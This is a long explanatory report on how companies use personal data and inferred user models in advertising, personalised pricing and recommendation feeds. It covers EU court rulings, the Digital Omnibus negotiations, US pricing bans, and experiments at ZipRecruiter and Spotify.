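| November 2023 to November 2024 | Consent, with a fee for refusing | Meta added a free alternative under pressure from the Commission, which later fined it |
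| November 2024 to January 2026 | Consent, with a free alternative | Meta agreed to present the choice differently |
| Since January 2026 | Consent to full personalisation, or limited personalisation with less data | |

The choice Meta offers now is much better than the one it offered in November 2023, because refusing no longer costs money. But as with ChatGPT's memory, people have to decide before they can know what the company will infer about them.

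### How much data an advertisement needs

Even with a user's consent, a company cannot use unlimited personal data for advertising. In case C-446/21, decided in October 2024, Schrems objected to Meta's use of data about him from other websites and apps. The CJEU ruled that data minimisation prevents a social network from using all the personal data it obtains for targeted advertising without a time limit or any distinction between types of data. It left the Austrian courts to decide which limits would be reasonable.

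The ruling matters because advertising is such a broad purpose. A company could describe almost any fact about a person as relevant, because it might slightly improve a prediction of what they will click. A shoe shop might reasonably want to reach people who looked at running shoes last month. The shop would find it much harder to explain why it needs a record of everything they read over ten years, even if the record improves predictions slightly. The court did not say where the limit lies between these cases, and companies will probably keep testing it.

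In January 2025, the CJEU applied an equally strict test to a much smaller piece of data, the customer's title. In case C-394/23, the French association Mousse challenged the railway company SNCF Connect, which made customers choose "Monsieur" or "Madame" when they bought a ticket online. The company wanted to address them personally in its messages. The court held that collecting titles for this purpose was not indispensable to a contract for a train journey, because the company could use a polite greeting that doesn't mention gender. SNCF Connect also argued that it needed titles for services such as women-only compartments on night trains. That might justify asking passengers who book such a compartment, but not asking everyone.

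Relying on legitimate interest would have been no easier for the company. It would have had to tell customers about that interest when it collected their data, and use only the data that was strictly necessary. The court added that the risk of discrimination on grounds of gender identity could outweigh the company's interest.

The ruling by Europe's highest court on forms of address confirms that a company can't make personalisation necessary just by deciding to personalise. A railway can carry a passenger without knowing their title. The answer would be different if the customer had asked for personalisation. For example, an assistant that offers to remember a user's diet has to store that information.

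### Data that reveal a trait indirectly

The rules are stricter for special-category data, such as data about health, religion and sexual orientation. The GDPR prohibits the use of such data unless one of a few exceptions applies, and legitimate interest isn't one of them. For advertising, the realistic exception is explicit consent. The Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from targeting advertisements by profiling people with such data, even if they consent.

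These rules cover sensitive traits that can be deduced from data, as well as those users openly state. In case C-184/20, decided in August 2022, a Lithuanian law required the heads of publicly funded organisations to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published the declarations online. One man refused to file his. The declarations included the name of a spouse or partner. A name is not sensitive in itself, but anyone who reads that a man's partner is called Jonas can deduce something about his sexual orientation. The CJEU held that publishing data from which people can deduce a sensitive trait counts as using special-category data.

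Later rulings applied the same reasoning to commercial data. In a case about online orders for medicines, summarised by the law firm Baker McKenzie, the CJEU held that the order details were health data because they linked a medicine to an identifiable person. This was true even for non-prescription medicines, even though the customer might have been buying for somebody else, and regardless of the seller's intentions. By this standard, a wrong guess that a shopper is pregnant can be special-category data.

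Schrems, by contrast, had disclosed the trait himself, mentioning at a public panel discussion in Vienna that he was gay. The GDPR has an exception for sensitive data that people have manifestly made public, but the CJEU held that his statement did not allow Meta to use other data about his sexual orientation, obtained outside Facebook, to personalise advertisements. As contextual integrity would suggest, someone can be open about a fact in one setting without agreeing to its use in every other.

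It is hard to know how indirectly data can reveal a sensitive trait and still count as sensitive. Kosinski and colleagues predicted sexual orientation from Likes for pop singers and television series, and nearly any long record of behaviour will contain such clues. If data count as sensitive whenever someone could deduce a sensitive trait from them, nearly all of what Meta holds is sensitive. Applying the label only once the company makes the deduction would protect people later than many would want. The cases so far involved fairly direct inferences, from a partner's name or a medicine, and don't settle how weak a clue can be.

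### The right to reasonable inferences

In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), Oxford researchers Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt proposed regulating the inferences companies draw about people. They argued that European law gave people more control over the data they supplied than over those inferences. In 2014, for example, the CJEU had held that an immigration authority's legal analysis of an application was not the applicant's personal data, although the facts in it were. In 2017, the court did treat an examiner's comments as the candidate's personal data, but it limited the candidate's use of the right to correction.

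Their proposal covers inferences that damage privacy or reputation, and inferences that are hard to verify but are used in important decisions. Before drawing such an inference, a company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for it, why the inference is relevant to the purpose, and whether the data and method are accurate and statistically reliable. Afterwards, people could challenge an inference they considered unreasonable.

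Inferring loan applicants' incomes from the advertisements they see on Facebook would fail on reliability, since the model that Chen and colleagues tested on Australian volunteers picked the right income bracket only 9% of the time. An accurate inference can also fail. If a chatbot company correctly worked out from someone's conversations that they were lonely, it would have to show that loneliness is an acceptable reason to advertise a dating service to them.

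Companies object that explaining their methods could expose trade secrets and that justifying thousands of inferences in advance would be expensive. The trade-secret objection looks weaker than it did in 2019. In February 2025 the CJEU held, in a case about automated credit checks, that a company can't simply cite trade secrets to avoid explaining a decision. It must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

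Another objection is that the right would duplicate existing law, and that Europe instead needs to enforce its current rules better. The GDPR already requires personal data to be accurate, relevant and fairly used, and the rulings on Facebook and SNCF Connect have made the relevance requirement strict. But these rules mostly help people who know that an inference exists, while a duty to justify inferences beforehand would apply whether or not anyone found out about them.

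The reliability requirement is more awkward, because a method can be statistically reliable for a population and still be wrong about most of the people it flags, as the earlier example of a rare trait showed. The requirement also gives companies a reason to collect more data to prove that their guesses are accurate, which could make the intrusion worse. Preventing that would depend on the questions about acceptability and relevance, on which regulators and companies are least likely to agree.

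### The dispute over "directly reveals"

In November 2025 a draft of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law, leaked from the European Commission. It would have limited special protection to data that "directly reveals" a sensitive trait of a specific person, moving the law in the opposite direction from the one Wachter and Mittelstadt favour. PYMNTS reports that the draft expressly excluded anything derived through an "intellectual operation involving comparison, cross-referencing, collation or deduction". That wording closely follows the CJEU's explanation in the Lithuanian case of why such data are protected.

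Digital Watch's *The future of EU data protection under the Omnibus Package* illustrates the effect. A statement such as "I am Muslim" would still have been protected as sensitive data, but a pattern of visits to a health clinic or a political website would not. A company would still have needed a legal basis under the GDPR to use the pattern, but legitimate interest would have become an option. The Digital Services Act's ban on targeting based on sensitive data would also have covered less, because it uses the GDPR's definition of sensitive data.

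The case for some narrowing is stronger than this example suggests. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL), a think tank funded by a law firm and more than 85 companies, argues in *Simplification that Delivers* (2026) that the present rule treats using a sensitive trait to exploit someone much the same as using it to reduce bias or support health research. CIPL says the rule has become an indiscriminate barrier, and that engineers respond to unclear rules by adding excessive approval procedures or abandoning valuable uses of data. It would prefer a test based on use, intent and the risk of harm. Meta's correction of its housing advertisements shows why the purpose matters, since the company had to estimate users' race to measure the disparity.

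Civil-society groups object that a company's intentions are a poor guide to what its data can reveal. *Why Digital Omnibus puts GDPR ePrivacy at risk* (2025), by the digital rights network EDRi, gives the example of Google's Street View cars. Google admitted in 2010 that the cars had collected fragments of emails and browsing data from unencrypted Wi-Fi networks. The company had first described this as anonymous technical information, but investigators found personal communications in it. EDRi uses the case to oppose a narrower definition of personal data, but it applies equally to sensitive data. Whether Google meant to identify anyone made no difference to the people whose emails it had collected. Regulators also can't easily check what a company intends.

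CIPL's test and the leaked draft are often treated as one industry position, yet they would protect different people.

| What a company does | Present law | Leaked draft | Test based on use and risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stores "I am Muslim" in a profile and does nothing else with it | Special protection | Special protection | Probably ordinary rules |
| Infers depression from conversations to choose advertisements | Special protection | Ordinary rules | Probably special protection |
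| Estimates race to check for bias | Special protection | Ordinary rules | Probably ordinary rules, with safeguards |

The leaked draft was weakest on inferred traits, where user models matter most. It would have given less protection to someone who kept a trait private, leaving a company to infer it, than to someone who announced it. A test based on how data is used avoids that result and deals sensibly with bias checks. Its weakness is enforcement, because a company could store sensitive inferences for a harmless purpose and later use them for a different one.

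### Where the negotiations stand

The Commission dropped the change before it published its formal proposal on 19 November 2025, as Digital Watch notes, so inferred traits can still be special-category data. The proposal did add an exception for sensitive data left over in AI systems. The Council of the EU's *Consultation on Omnibus VII (GDPR/P2B/ePrivacy) Digital rules* (2026), a compromise text circulated among governments in March 2026, sets out the conditions. Developers would have to try to avoid collecting such data and remove any they find. If removal took disproportionate effort, such as re-engineering the model, they would instead have to stop the system from using the data in its outputs or disclosing them. The exception would not apply where the sensitive data are necessary for the purpose of the processing, so it should not help a company that deliberately infers illnesses to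 sell advertising.

CIPL welcomes the exception but considers it too narrow. EDRi's *Beyond Simplification* warns that the exception would weaken protection for stated and inferred traits, especially in large, opaque systems.

The definition of personal data has been at least as fiercely disputed. The Commission proposed that data should not count as personal for a company that has no realistic means of identifying the person, even if somebody else could. CIPL gives the example of a firm that analyses coded records without holding the key. The firm can't answer a person's request for access because it doesn't know whose record is whose, yet it may have to accept a legal duty to do so. EDRi replies that advertisers can use cookies and device identifiers to follow people across services without learning their names. If companies holding these identifiers could treat them as non-personal, much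 of the tracking industry might fall outside the GDPR. This objection is serious because an advertising system doesn't need a person's name to build a user model.

The Council of the EU, which represents the national governments, sided with EDRi on this point in the position it agreed on 21 October 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the position keeps the existing definition and adds standards for pseudonymisation, the replacement of names with codes. It would also let companies train AI on personal data under legitimate interest, with a right to object, according to Rudl (2026) in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position.

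The Council also rejected the part of the Commission's proposal that privacy groups liked, which would have let people set their choice about tracking once, for example in the browser, and required websites to respect it. Rudl reports that Germany and France opposed this because they feared for European businesses. The Council would instead widen the list of purposes that need no consent, such as measuring audiences, and stop websites from asking again within four months of an answer.

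Neither side is satisfied. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) criticised an earlier compromise for moving much of the reform into explanatory passages and guidance from regulators. In LDH's *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026), published on 19 November, a coalition of civil-society groups, unions, academics and companies said the package would still weaken fundamental rights and make the law more complicated.

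As of December 2026, the GDPR has not changed. The European Parliament has yet to agree its position, which Rudl expects in February 2027. It must do so before it can negotiate a final text with the Council and the Commission. noyb's *Ranking* counts more than 1,000 proposed amendments on privacy.

### Advertisements in ChatGPT

The existing rules therefore apply to the advertisements that OpenAI brought to ChatGPT in Europe in August 2026. *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes two levels of personalisation for people on the Free and Go plans. The first uses the topic of the current conversation, the user's general location and the type of device, so someone who asks for help choosing a mattress may see an advertisement for one. The second requires the user to opt in and can also use their activity within ChatGPT, including advertisements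 they have interacted with and context from conversations.

This explains why accounts differ on whether ChatGPT's advertisements use past chats. Advertisements at the first level do not use memories or earlier chats. The description of the second level is broad enough to include earlier chats, so advertisements may draw on them if a user opts in.

The second level relies on consent, and OpenAI's request compares well with Meta's in 2023 because people who decline keep the same chatbot without paying more, and see advertisements based on less data. OpenAI would still have to respect the ruling in Schrems's case, so a user's agreement to personalised advertisements would not let it search years of conversations for anything that might sell a product.

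The first level starts without an opt-in, so it needs a legal basis other than consent. Contractual necessity would be a weak basis, because ChatGPT can answer a question about mattresses without advertising any. Legitimate interest is much more plausible. OpenAI has an interest in funding a free service, the first level uses little data, and people are used to search engines that show advertisements related to what they have just typed. The first level does not resemble the constant monitoring that the CJEU objected to at Facebook.

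The argument does not hold when the conversation is sensitive. If the user says they want a new mattress because of a slipped disc, for example, the chat contains health data, and legitimate interest is no longer enough to justify using that detail to choose an advertisement. When OpenAI announced its first advertising tests in January 2026, it said it would not show advertisements near sensitive topics such as health and politics. That is a sensible precaution, but people mention illnesses while asking about furniture, travel and work, so a filter that checks only the main topic will miss some of them.

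OpenAI says that advertisers receive only totals, such as the number of views and clicks, and never see chats or memories. Advertisers may still learn something about a user from a click. If an advertisement appears only in conversations about debt, the advertiser can guess that anyone who clicks on it was discussing debt. The Facebook advertisements shown to the Australian volunteers revealed the volunteers' traits in much the same way.

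Meta has gone further outside the EU. Since 16 December 2025 it has used people's conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, to personalise posts and advertisements on its platforms. In Meta's example, someone who chats about hiking might later see advertisements for hiking boots. Meta said it would not use conversations about religion, health, politics or sexual orientation for advertising, but it did not let users opt out of the practice as a whole. The launch excluded the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea.

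Under the tests in C-252/21, Meta would find it hard to introduce the same system in Europe without asking users for consent. Someone who asks an assistant about a holiday would not necessarily expect the conversation to affect what they see on Instagram weeks later. The DMA also requires Meta to get consent before combining data from its main services. Excluding sensitive conversations would not prevent sensitive inferences, because Meta could still infer a person's religion from a question about which nearby restaurants serve halal food.

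## Prices set from personal data

The data that help a company choose an advertisement can also help it choose a price. Personalised pricing, which critics call surveillance pricing, means charging people different prices for the same thing based on their personal data. The seller usually wants to estimate each customer's willingness to pay, the highest price at which they would still buy.

A ride fare is personalised only if two people who order the same ride from the same place at the same moment get different prices because of what the app knows or has guessed about them. When a concert ends and thousands of people order rides at once, the fare rises for all of them because of demand. Insurers and lenders also set prices from personal data, but mainly because some customers cost them more than others.

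### How sellers estimate willingness to pay

A sale doesn't reveal the buyer's limit, because someone who pays $30 for headphones might have paid $50, but sellers can look for indirect clues. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, published early findings about companies that sell pricing tools. The possible clues included a shopper's location, the price bracket of past purchases, and whether the shopper sorts products from lowest to highest price. In one hypothetical example, a seller infers that a shopper who pays for fast delivery of infant formula is probably a rushed parent who cares less about the price. Like predictions of traits from Facebook Likes, such guesses can be right on average but wrong about many individuals.

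A more rigorous method is to quote prices at random, record who buys, and fit a model that predicts each customer's chance of buying at each price. If serving another customer costs nothing, the seller then picks the price with the highest expected revenue:

expected revenue = price × probability of buying at that price

Suppose the model estimates that one customer has a 20% chance of buying at $199 and a 15% chance at $299. The expected revenues are $39.80 and $44.85, so the seller quotes $299. If another customer has a 20% chance of buying at $199 but only a 10% chance at $299, the expected revenue at the higher price is $29.90, so the seller quotes $199.

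### Who gains and who loses

For example, a seller with no costs might have six possible buyers. Three value the product at 10, 10 and 8, and the other three value it at 5, 5 and 4. If the seller must charge everyone the same, the most profitable price is 5, which five people pay. If personal data let the seller tell the two groups apart, the most profitable prices are 8 for the first group and 4 for the second. Consumer surplus is the difference between what buyers were willing to pay and what they do pay.

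| | One price of 5 | Prices of 8 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller's revenue | 25 | 36 |
| Surplus of the first group | 13 | 4 |
| Surplus of the second group | 0 | 2 |
| People who buy | 5 | 6 |

Buyers' total surplus falls from 13 to 6, but the second group gains 2, and one person who had been priced out can now buy. If the seller knew the most each of the six people would pay, it could charge them exactly that, earn 42 and leave them no surplus.

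The result depends on what the single price would have been. If the second group valued the product at only 4, 3 and 3, the seller's best single price would be 8, and nobody in that group would buy. With separate prices of 8 and 3, the first group would still pay 8, and the second group would buy too. Economic theory therefore doesn't establish whether personalised prices hurt buyers in general.

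### The ZipRecruiter experiment

*Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (Dubé and Misra, 2022) tested personalised pricing with ZipRecruiter, a job site that is free for job seekers and charges employers a monthly subscription. The employers in the study typically had fewer than 50 staff and one to three jobs to fill. The site had been charging them $99 a month.

For a month in 2015, ZipRecruiter quoted 7,867 new customers one of ten prices at random, from $19 to $399. Doubling the price from $99 to about $199 reduced sales by only a quarter, so the company had been charging far less than it could. Dubé and Misra then modelled how different employers responded to price. They used only the answers employers gave at registration, such as their state, the type of job, the benefits it offered and the number of vacancies, and not cookies or browsing records.

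The best single price, according to the model, was $327. The table compares charging every employer this price with setting a separate price for each. Both amounts are averages over everyone who was quoted a price, including those who didn't buy.

| Pricing | Share who buy | Revenue | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| $327 for everyone | 12% | $39 | $95 |
| Personalised, no limit | 12% | $47 | $71 |
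| Personalised, at most $499 | 13% | $42 | $93 |

Personalised prices without a limit raised revenue by 19% and reduced consumer surplus by 25%. Buyers lost more than the company gained, unlike in the example with six buyers, where the total rose. The share of employers who bought did not increase, presumably because high prices drove away about as many as low prices attracted. The 25% is uncertain because about a quarter of the personalised prices, which went up to $6,292, were above $399, the highest price tested.

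ZipRecruiter's managers were unwilling to charge more than $499. With that cap, surplus fell by only 2% and revenue still rose by 8%. In a second experiment, revenue per potential customer was $41.59 with capped personalised prices, $22.57 with a single price of $99 and $37.79 with a single price of $249. The advantage of personalised prices over the single $249 price was close to the model's prediction, but it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

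### Why economists disagree about the result

Personalised prices without a cap were below $327 for 63% of the employers. Most customers therefore gained, but customers as a whole lost because a minority lost a lot. Small companies hiring part-time staff were the most likely to gain, and larger ones offering full-time jobs with good benefits were the most likely to lose. Dubé and Misra show that personalised prices are the better option if a dollar of surplus counts for more when it goes to a customer who has little.

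The 63% figure also depends on which standard price the personalised prices are compared with. ZipRecruiter had been charging $99, and no employer's personalised price was lower than that. After the first experiment, the company raised its standard price to $249, not $327. Compared with charging everyone $249, the capped personalised prices would have reduced consumer surplus by 11%.

Limiting the data the site could use did not reliably protect customers. They had less surplus under every combination of data the researchers tried than under the single price of $327. They did worse when the site could use only the benefits a job offered than when it could also use the type of company and the number of vacancies. Data minimisation may improve privacy without making prices fairer.

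The researchers expected no response from ZipRecruiter's rivals, but competition could change the outcome. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) cites theoretical work in which companies use personal data to offer discounts to each other's customers, which lowers average prices. However, the FTC cites a 2024 model in which buyers can be worse off when only some companies can personalise prices than when all or none can. A market where one large company has far more data than its competitors would fit that model.

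### What companies are known to do

The FTC staff's 2025 findings came from documents supplied by six companies, including Mastercard and McKinsey, that sell pricing tools or advice. Together they had at least 250 clients, among them grocers and clothing shops. Several said their tools increased clients' revenue by 2% to 5%. The findings show that businesses buy tools for targeting prices and discounts, but not that any particular shopper paid more because of personal data. Some of the companies denied that their tools were designed to set individual prices.

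Many of the examples were hypothetical, and some did not involve different prices at all. In one, a shop that identifies a customer as a new parent puts expensive baby thermometers at the top of the search results. The parent may spend more even though each thermometer costs the same for everyone. Ferguson (2025), who now chairs the FTC, criticised the agency in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* for publishing "hypothetical use cases rather than robust factual findings" before the study was complete.

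On 28 October, the FTC (2026), under Ferguson, ordered Delta, United, JetBlue, Uber, Lyft, DoorDash, Instacart, Target and Walmart to explain how they set prices. It also asked about drivers' pay, since an app that can estimate the most a passenger will pay could also estimate the least a driver will accept. According to James (2026), in *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*, the orders are part of a study, not a finding of wrongdoing, and each company has 45 days to reply, which is until around the middle of December. In ABC News' *FTC orders Walmart, Delta and others to share how they use personal data* (2026), Delta, JetBlue and Walmart deny using personal data to set individual prices.

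The best evidence of shoppers paying different prices at the same moment comes from Instacart, a grocery delivery app. For Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025), 437 volunteers in four cities added the same products from the same shop to their baskets at the same time. 6abc's *Instacart responds to new report on grocery store price experiments* (2025) reports that a box of crackers in Seattle cost some people $3.99 and others $4.89, a 23% gap. Because the orders were simultaneous, changes in demand can't explain the difference.

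Personal data may not explain why Instacart shoppers saw different prices. KSL's *Instacart's AI technology is hiking prices as much as 20%* reports that the tests were meant to measure how sensitive shoppers are to price. A seller can measure that by assigning prices at random, as ZipRecruiter did in its first experiment, before it had any personalised prices. The Instacart study therefore shows that prices differed, but not that anyone's data determined what they paid. The shoppers who paid more for crackers still had a reasonable complaint, because they didn't know they were in an experiment. Instacart has since stopped offering such tests to grocers, according to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*.

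The clearest public cases of prices based on personal data involve location. Kim (2026), in *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data*, describes a television that cost $499 or $599 in Target's app, depending on whether the shopper was inside the shop or in its car park. Smalley (2026), in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*, reports that Target paid $5 million in 2022 to settle a lawsuit by Californian prosecutors, who accused it of showing lower prices to people in the car park. People already inside a shop are less likely to go elsewhere. Smalley also describes a reporter who found cheaper New York hotel rooms by making his browser appear to be in Phoenix instead of San Francisco.

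These prices depended on a single fact about the customer and required no detailed user model. A whistleblower made a more troubling claim, that a large ride company charged people more when their phone batteries were low. The New York City Council cited the claim, but nobody has published data confirming it.

### Disclosure rules and bans in the United States

Some American laws require sellers to disclose personalised prices, while others forbid them. (In the EU, a seller would also need a legal basis for using the data, as it would for advertising.)

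| Authority | Rule | Status |
|---|---|---|
| New York State | Disclose that an algorithm set the price using personal data | In force |
| FTC | Disclose personalised prices where customers would expect one price for all | Draft, open for comment until 21 November 2026 |
| Maryland | Ban | Passed in April 2026 |
| Connecticut and New Jersey | Ban | Enacted |
| Seattle | Ban | Enacted in October 2026 |
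| New York City | Ban, except for genuine discounts and rewards | Passed on 12 November 2026, awaiting the mayor's signature the next day |
| New York State | Ban, with some exceptions | Passed in June 2026, still unsigned in mid-November |

New York State's disclosure law was already in effect by April, according to *FTC Oversight Hearing* (2026). The FTC's *Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026) would ask for more detail, with sellers disclosing that a price is personalised, the basis for personalising it and the types of data involved. The FTC considers hiding these facts likely to break the existing law against unfair or deceptive practices, so the policy wouldn't create a new offence. The FTC acknowledges that it has no power to ban personalised pricing outright. It also accepts that insurance and credit prices have to depend on the customer, and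 that other prices vary with local demand.

Maryland's ban was the first in the country, as the law firm Steptoe notes in *I Always Feel Like Somebody's Watching Me*. New York City's council voted 44 to 5 for a ban that would cover shops as well as websites, with fines of up to $1,000 for each violation. It would still allow loyalty schemes, buy-one-get-one-free offers, and discounts for students and veterans, provided they are "legitimate and transparent". Mayor Zohran Mamdani welcomed the vote. New York State's ban is less certain. Governor Kathy Hochul had left it unsigned for months, and Smalley reports that its supporters fear she will weaken it.

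The exception for discounts will probably cause the most disputes. A shop that wants to charge one person $8 and another $4 can set a list price of $8 and send the second person a coupon. The discount is easy to defend if anyone can qualify by joining a scheme or showing a student card, but much harder to defend if an algorithm sends the coupon only to people it predicts would not buy at $8. In one hypothetical example from FTC staff, a pharmacy leaves its regular customers out of a promotion because they would buy anyway, and those customers never learn about the discount.

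### The case for and against a ban

CCIA argues that personalised pricing mostly means discounts for people who would otherwise not buy, and that these people are often poorer. A ban could therefore cost them money. In the example with six buyers, returning to a single price would take 2 from the second group and leave one person with nothing. CCIA adds that sellers' estimates of what a customer would pay are imperfect, so cautious sellers charge less than their best estimate.

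The evidence for this argument is weaker than the association suggests. The association describes a field experiment in which more than 60% of "individual consumers" paid less, and says that those who benefited were mainly shoppers with tighter budgets or less urgent needs. That description matches the ZipRecruiter study, but ZipRecruiter's customers were businesses, and most of them paid less only compared with a $327 price that the company never adopted. The experiment contains no information about household budgets.

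Willingness to pay is also a poor measure of wealth. A poor person whose phone is dying at midnight may accept a very high fare that a rich person with time to compare apps would avoid. Sellers who personalise prices can charge more to people who are desperate, ill-informed or unable to shop around, and location can act as a proxy for race. George Slover of the Center for Democracy and Technology, quoted by Smalley, objects that buyers are no longer anonymous to sellers setting prices. If any search or purchase might raise a later price, people have a reason to hide ordinary behaviour.

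Disclosure solves only part of the problem. A buyer who learns that a price is personalised can use a private browser window or try another shop, as the FTC suggests. But the draft's disclosures would not include what other people pay, so the buyer still couldn't tell whether the price was a discount or a surcharge. Disclosure would be even less useful to someone stranded with a phone that is about to run out of battery.

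Opponents can fairly object that lawmakers are acting before anyone has shown how common the practice is or how much it costs consumers. Uber and other companies argued against the city's bill (Tissera, 2026, *Julie Menin’s surveillance pricing ban passes the council*). The replies to the FTC's orders could provide much better evidence if the agency publishes enough of them.

A ban that allows open discounts seems better than either a complete ban or disclosure alone. If the second group in the example were students, a seller could charge 8, offer a student price of 4, and get the same result without a user model. The losers would be poorer buyers who don't belong to any group that a shop can easily recognise. Shops could reach some of them with discounts for anyone who receives food assistance, though buyers would have to disclose a low income at the till to claim one.

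## Experiments on personalised recommendations and feeds

Companies also use user models to choose which podcasts, videos, products and political posts people come across. The best-known warning about this is *The Filter Bubble* (2011), by the American activist Eli Pariser. *Characterizing Abhorrent, Misinformative, and Mistargeted Content on YouTube* (2021) summarises Pariser's filter bubble as a state of intellectual isolation in which a person meets fewer opposing views because an algorithm guesses what they would like to see.

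The argument contains two claims that need different evidence. One is that personalisation causes narrowing, meaning that it reduces the variety of what one person sees or consumes. The other is that it changes what people believe, for example by making them more extreme or more hostile to their opponents. Either could be true without the other. A feed of only football is narrow but may not affect a person's politics, while a feed with a wide mix of angry posts could change opinions.

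### How researchers measure variety

A common measure of variety is Shannon entropy, which is higher when people spread their attention more evenly over more topics:

entropy = −(*s*₁ log₂ *s*₁ + *s*₂ log₂ *s*₂ + …)

Each *s* is the share of one topic. Suppose someone's listening is 50% news, 25% sport and 25% comedy. Since log₂ 0.5 is −1 and log₂ 0.25 is −2, the entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits. If the shares change to 80%, 10% and 10%, the entropy falls to about 0.92 bits. Someone who listens only to news has an entropy of 0. The formula doesn't measure how different the topics are, so splitting time equally between tennis and football gives the same entropy as splitting it equally between tennis and opera.

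Each person's choices can become more varied while people as a group become more alike. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with four users who each consume one of four items, A, B, C and D. If a recommender leads all four to consume A and B, each user now consumes two items instead of one, but nobody consumes C or D any more. Each person's choices can also narrow while people become less alike. For example, two people might each divide their listening equally between news and sport, until one listens only to news and the other only to sport. Each person's entropy falls from 1 bit to 0, although together they still listen to as much of each as before.

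### The Spotify podcast experiment

Holtz and colleagues, four of whom worked for Spotify, tested personalised podcast recommendations in Spotify's app for two weeks in April and May 2019. The 852,937 participants were paying users in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. All had a shelf of ten podcasts near the top of the app's home screen. For 405,401 of them, a neural network chose the podcasts using their music history and demographics. The other 447,536 saw the ten podcasts most popular with people of their gender, age group and country, so the experiment compared a detailed user model with a crude one.

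People with the personalised shelf played 28.9% more podcasts. The absolute increase was small, about 22 podcasts per 1,000 users, because few people in either group played any. The increase came from new listeners. The number of people who played at least one podcast rose by 36%, while people who would have listened anyway played slightly fewer podcasts.

Among listeners who played something, average entropy was 11.5% lower with the personalised shelf. A measure of how much listeners differed from one another rose by 6%. Plays were also less concentrated on the biggest hits, so personalisation helped smaller shows find an audience.

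The 11.5% figure is weaker evidence of narrowing than it seems. The personalised shelf attracted people who would otherwise have played nothing, so the listeners in the two groups differed. Holtz and colleagues acknowledge this and separately estimate the effect on people who would have listened with either shelf. Entropy fell for them too, but the estimate assumes that age, gender and account age capture the relevant differences between these people and those who listened only because the shelf was personalised.

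A more basic problem is that people listened to few podcasts, about 1.5 each among those whom the personalised shelf attracted. When someone plays a single podcast, the entropy depends entirely on how its publisher labelled it. A show labelled "comedy" gives 0, and one labelled "comedy" and "stories" gives 1 bit. The researchers could not tell how much of the fall came from podcasts with fewer labels. When they included everybody and counted non-listeners as 0, average entropy rose by 21%, because more people had started listening, and going from no podcasts to one hardly narrows what someone hears.

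The personalised shelf also slightly affected what people found elsewhere in the app, where listeners' entropy was 3.3% lower. The effects shrank quickly once the experiment ended, but the later data are hard to interpret because Spotify gave the personalised shelf to all users in late May. Two weeks of fixed recommendations also can't show the effect of years of constantly updated ones.

### Shopping, news and films

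In a 2019 field experiment by Dokyun Lee and Kartik Hosanagar, recommendations had almost the opposite effect on sales. According to Holtz and colleagues, each customer's purchases stayed about as varied as before or became more varied, while total sales became concentrated on fewer products. This resembles the example in which everyone ends up with A and B. Collaborative filtering can produce this pattern because it has the most data about popular products.

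Holtz and colleagues suggest that their results differ from Lee and Hosanagar's partly because they counted categories, while Lee and Hosanagar counted products. That can't be the whole explanation, since plays on Spotify were also less concentrated when Holtz and colleagues counted individual podcasts. The algorithm and the type of product probably matter as well. Holtz and colleagues also cite a third experiment, on a news website, in which personalisation narrowed what each person read, even in sections that the site did not personalise.

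Outside these experiments, the evidence for narrowing is modest. *Characterizing Abhorrent, Misinformative, and Mistargeted Content on YouTube* describes a study that followed users of a film recommender over time and found that the recommender exposed them to slightly narrower content. A study of Google News found no strong evidence of a filter bubble.

The effect of personalisation on variety also depends on what would replace it. Zielnicki and colleagues estimated that ranking by popularity, which gives everyone the same list of hits, would reduce variety at Netflix. Comparing personalisation with people's own searching can give a different answer. Holtz and colleagues cite an analysis of Spotify data in which the music people chose themselves was more varied than what the algorithm played them. Listeners with varied tastes were also less likely to leave the service. If variety is what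 keeps them there, Spotify could have a commercial reason to avoid narrowing their listening.

When the Chinese shopping company Alibaba stopped using personal data to choose homepage recommendations for a random sample of its customers, clicks and purchases from the homepage fell steeply. This result, like the additional podcasts on Spotify, suggests that personalisation helps people find things they are willing to choose. It does not measure how much better off they are, because a person may regret a purchase or could have found something just as good by searching.

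### How feedback loops narrow choice

Feedback loops can also cause narrowing. Suppose someone likes comedies and dramas equally and watches 30% of the titles a service recommends, whatever the genre. The service recommends six comedies and four dramas. On average, the person watches 1.8 comedies and 1.2 dramas, so comedies make up 60% of their viewing. If the service treats this as a preference for comedies and next recommends eight comedies and two dramas, the comedy share will rise to 80%, although the person's taste has not changed. The service could avoid the mistake by dividing the number of titles watched in each genre by the number recommended, which gives 30% for both.

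The same loop can widen a gap between groups. If a job site initially shows engineering vacancies to slightly more men than women, the vacancies will get more clicks from men, even if both sexes are equally interested. A system that learns from click totals will then show the vacancies to even more men.

In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017), Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt simulated such loops and found that they made users more alike. *T-RECS* (2021), which describes software for repeating such simulations, explains the set-up. Every item has a true value for each user, who knows that value only roughly. At each of 100 steps, ten new items appear, and each user picks an item they have not picked before from a list of recommendations. Items near the top of the list are more likely to attract attention. The researchers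 could compare users' behaviour with how they would have behaved if the system had known everyone's true preferences.

Users' choices became more similar than perfect recommendations would have made them. Some similarity is expected, because people with similar tastes should end up making similar choices. The extra similarity came from the system's own influence, and users did not get more value from their choices in return.

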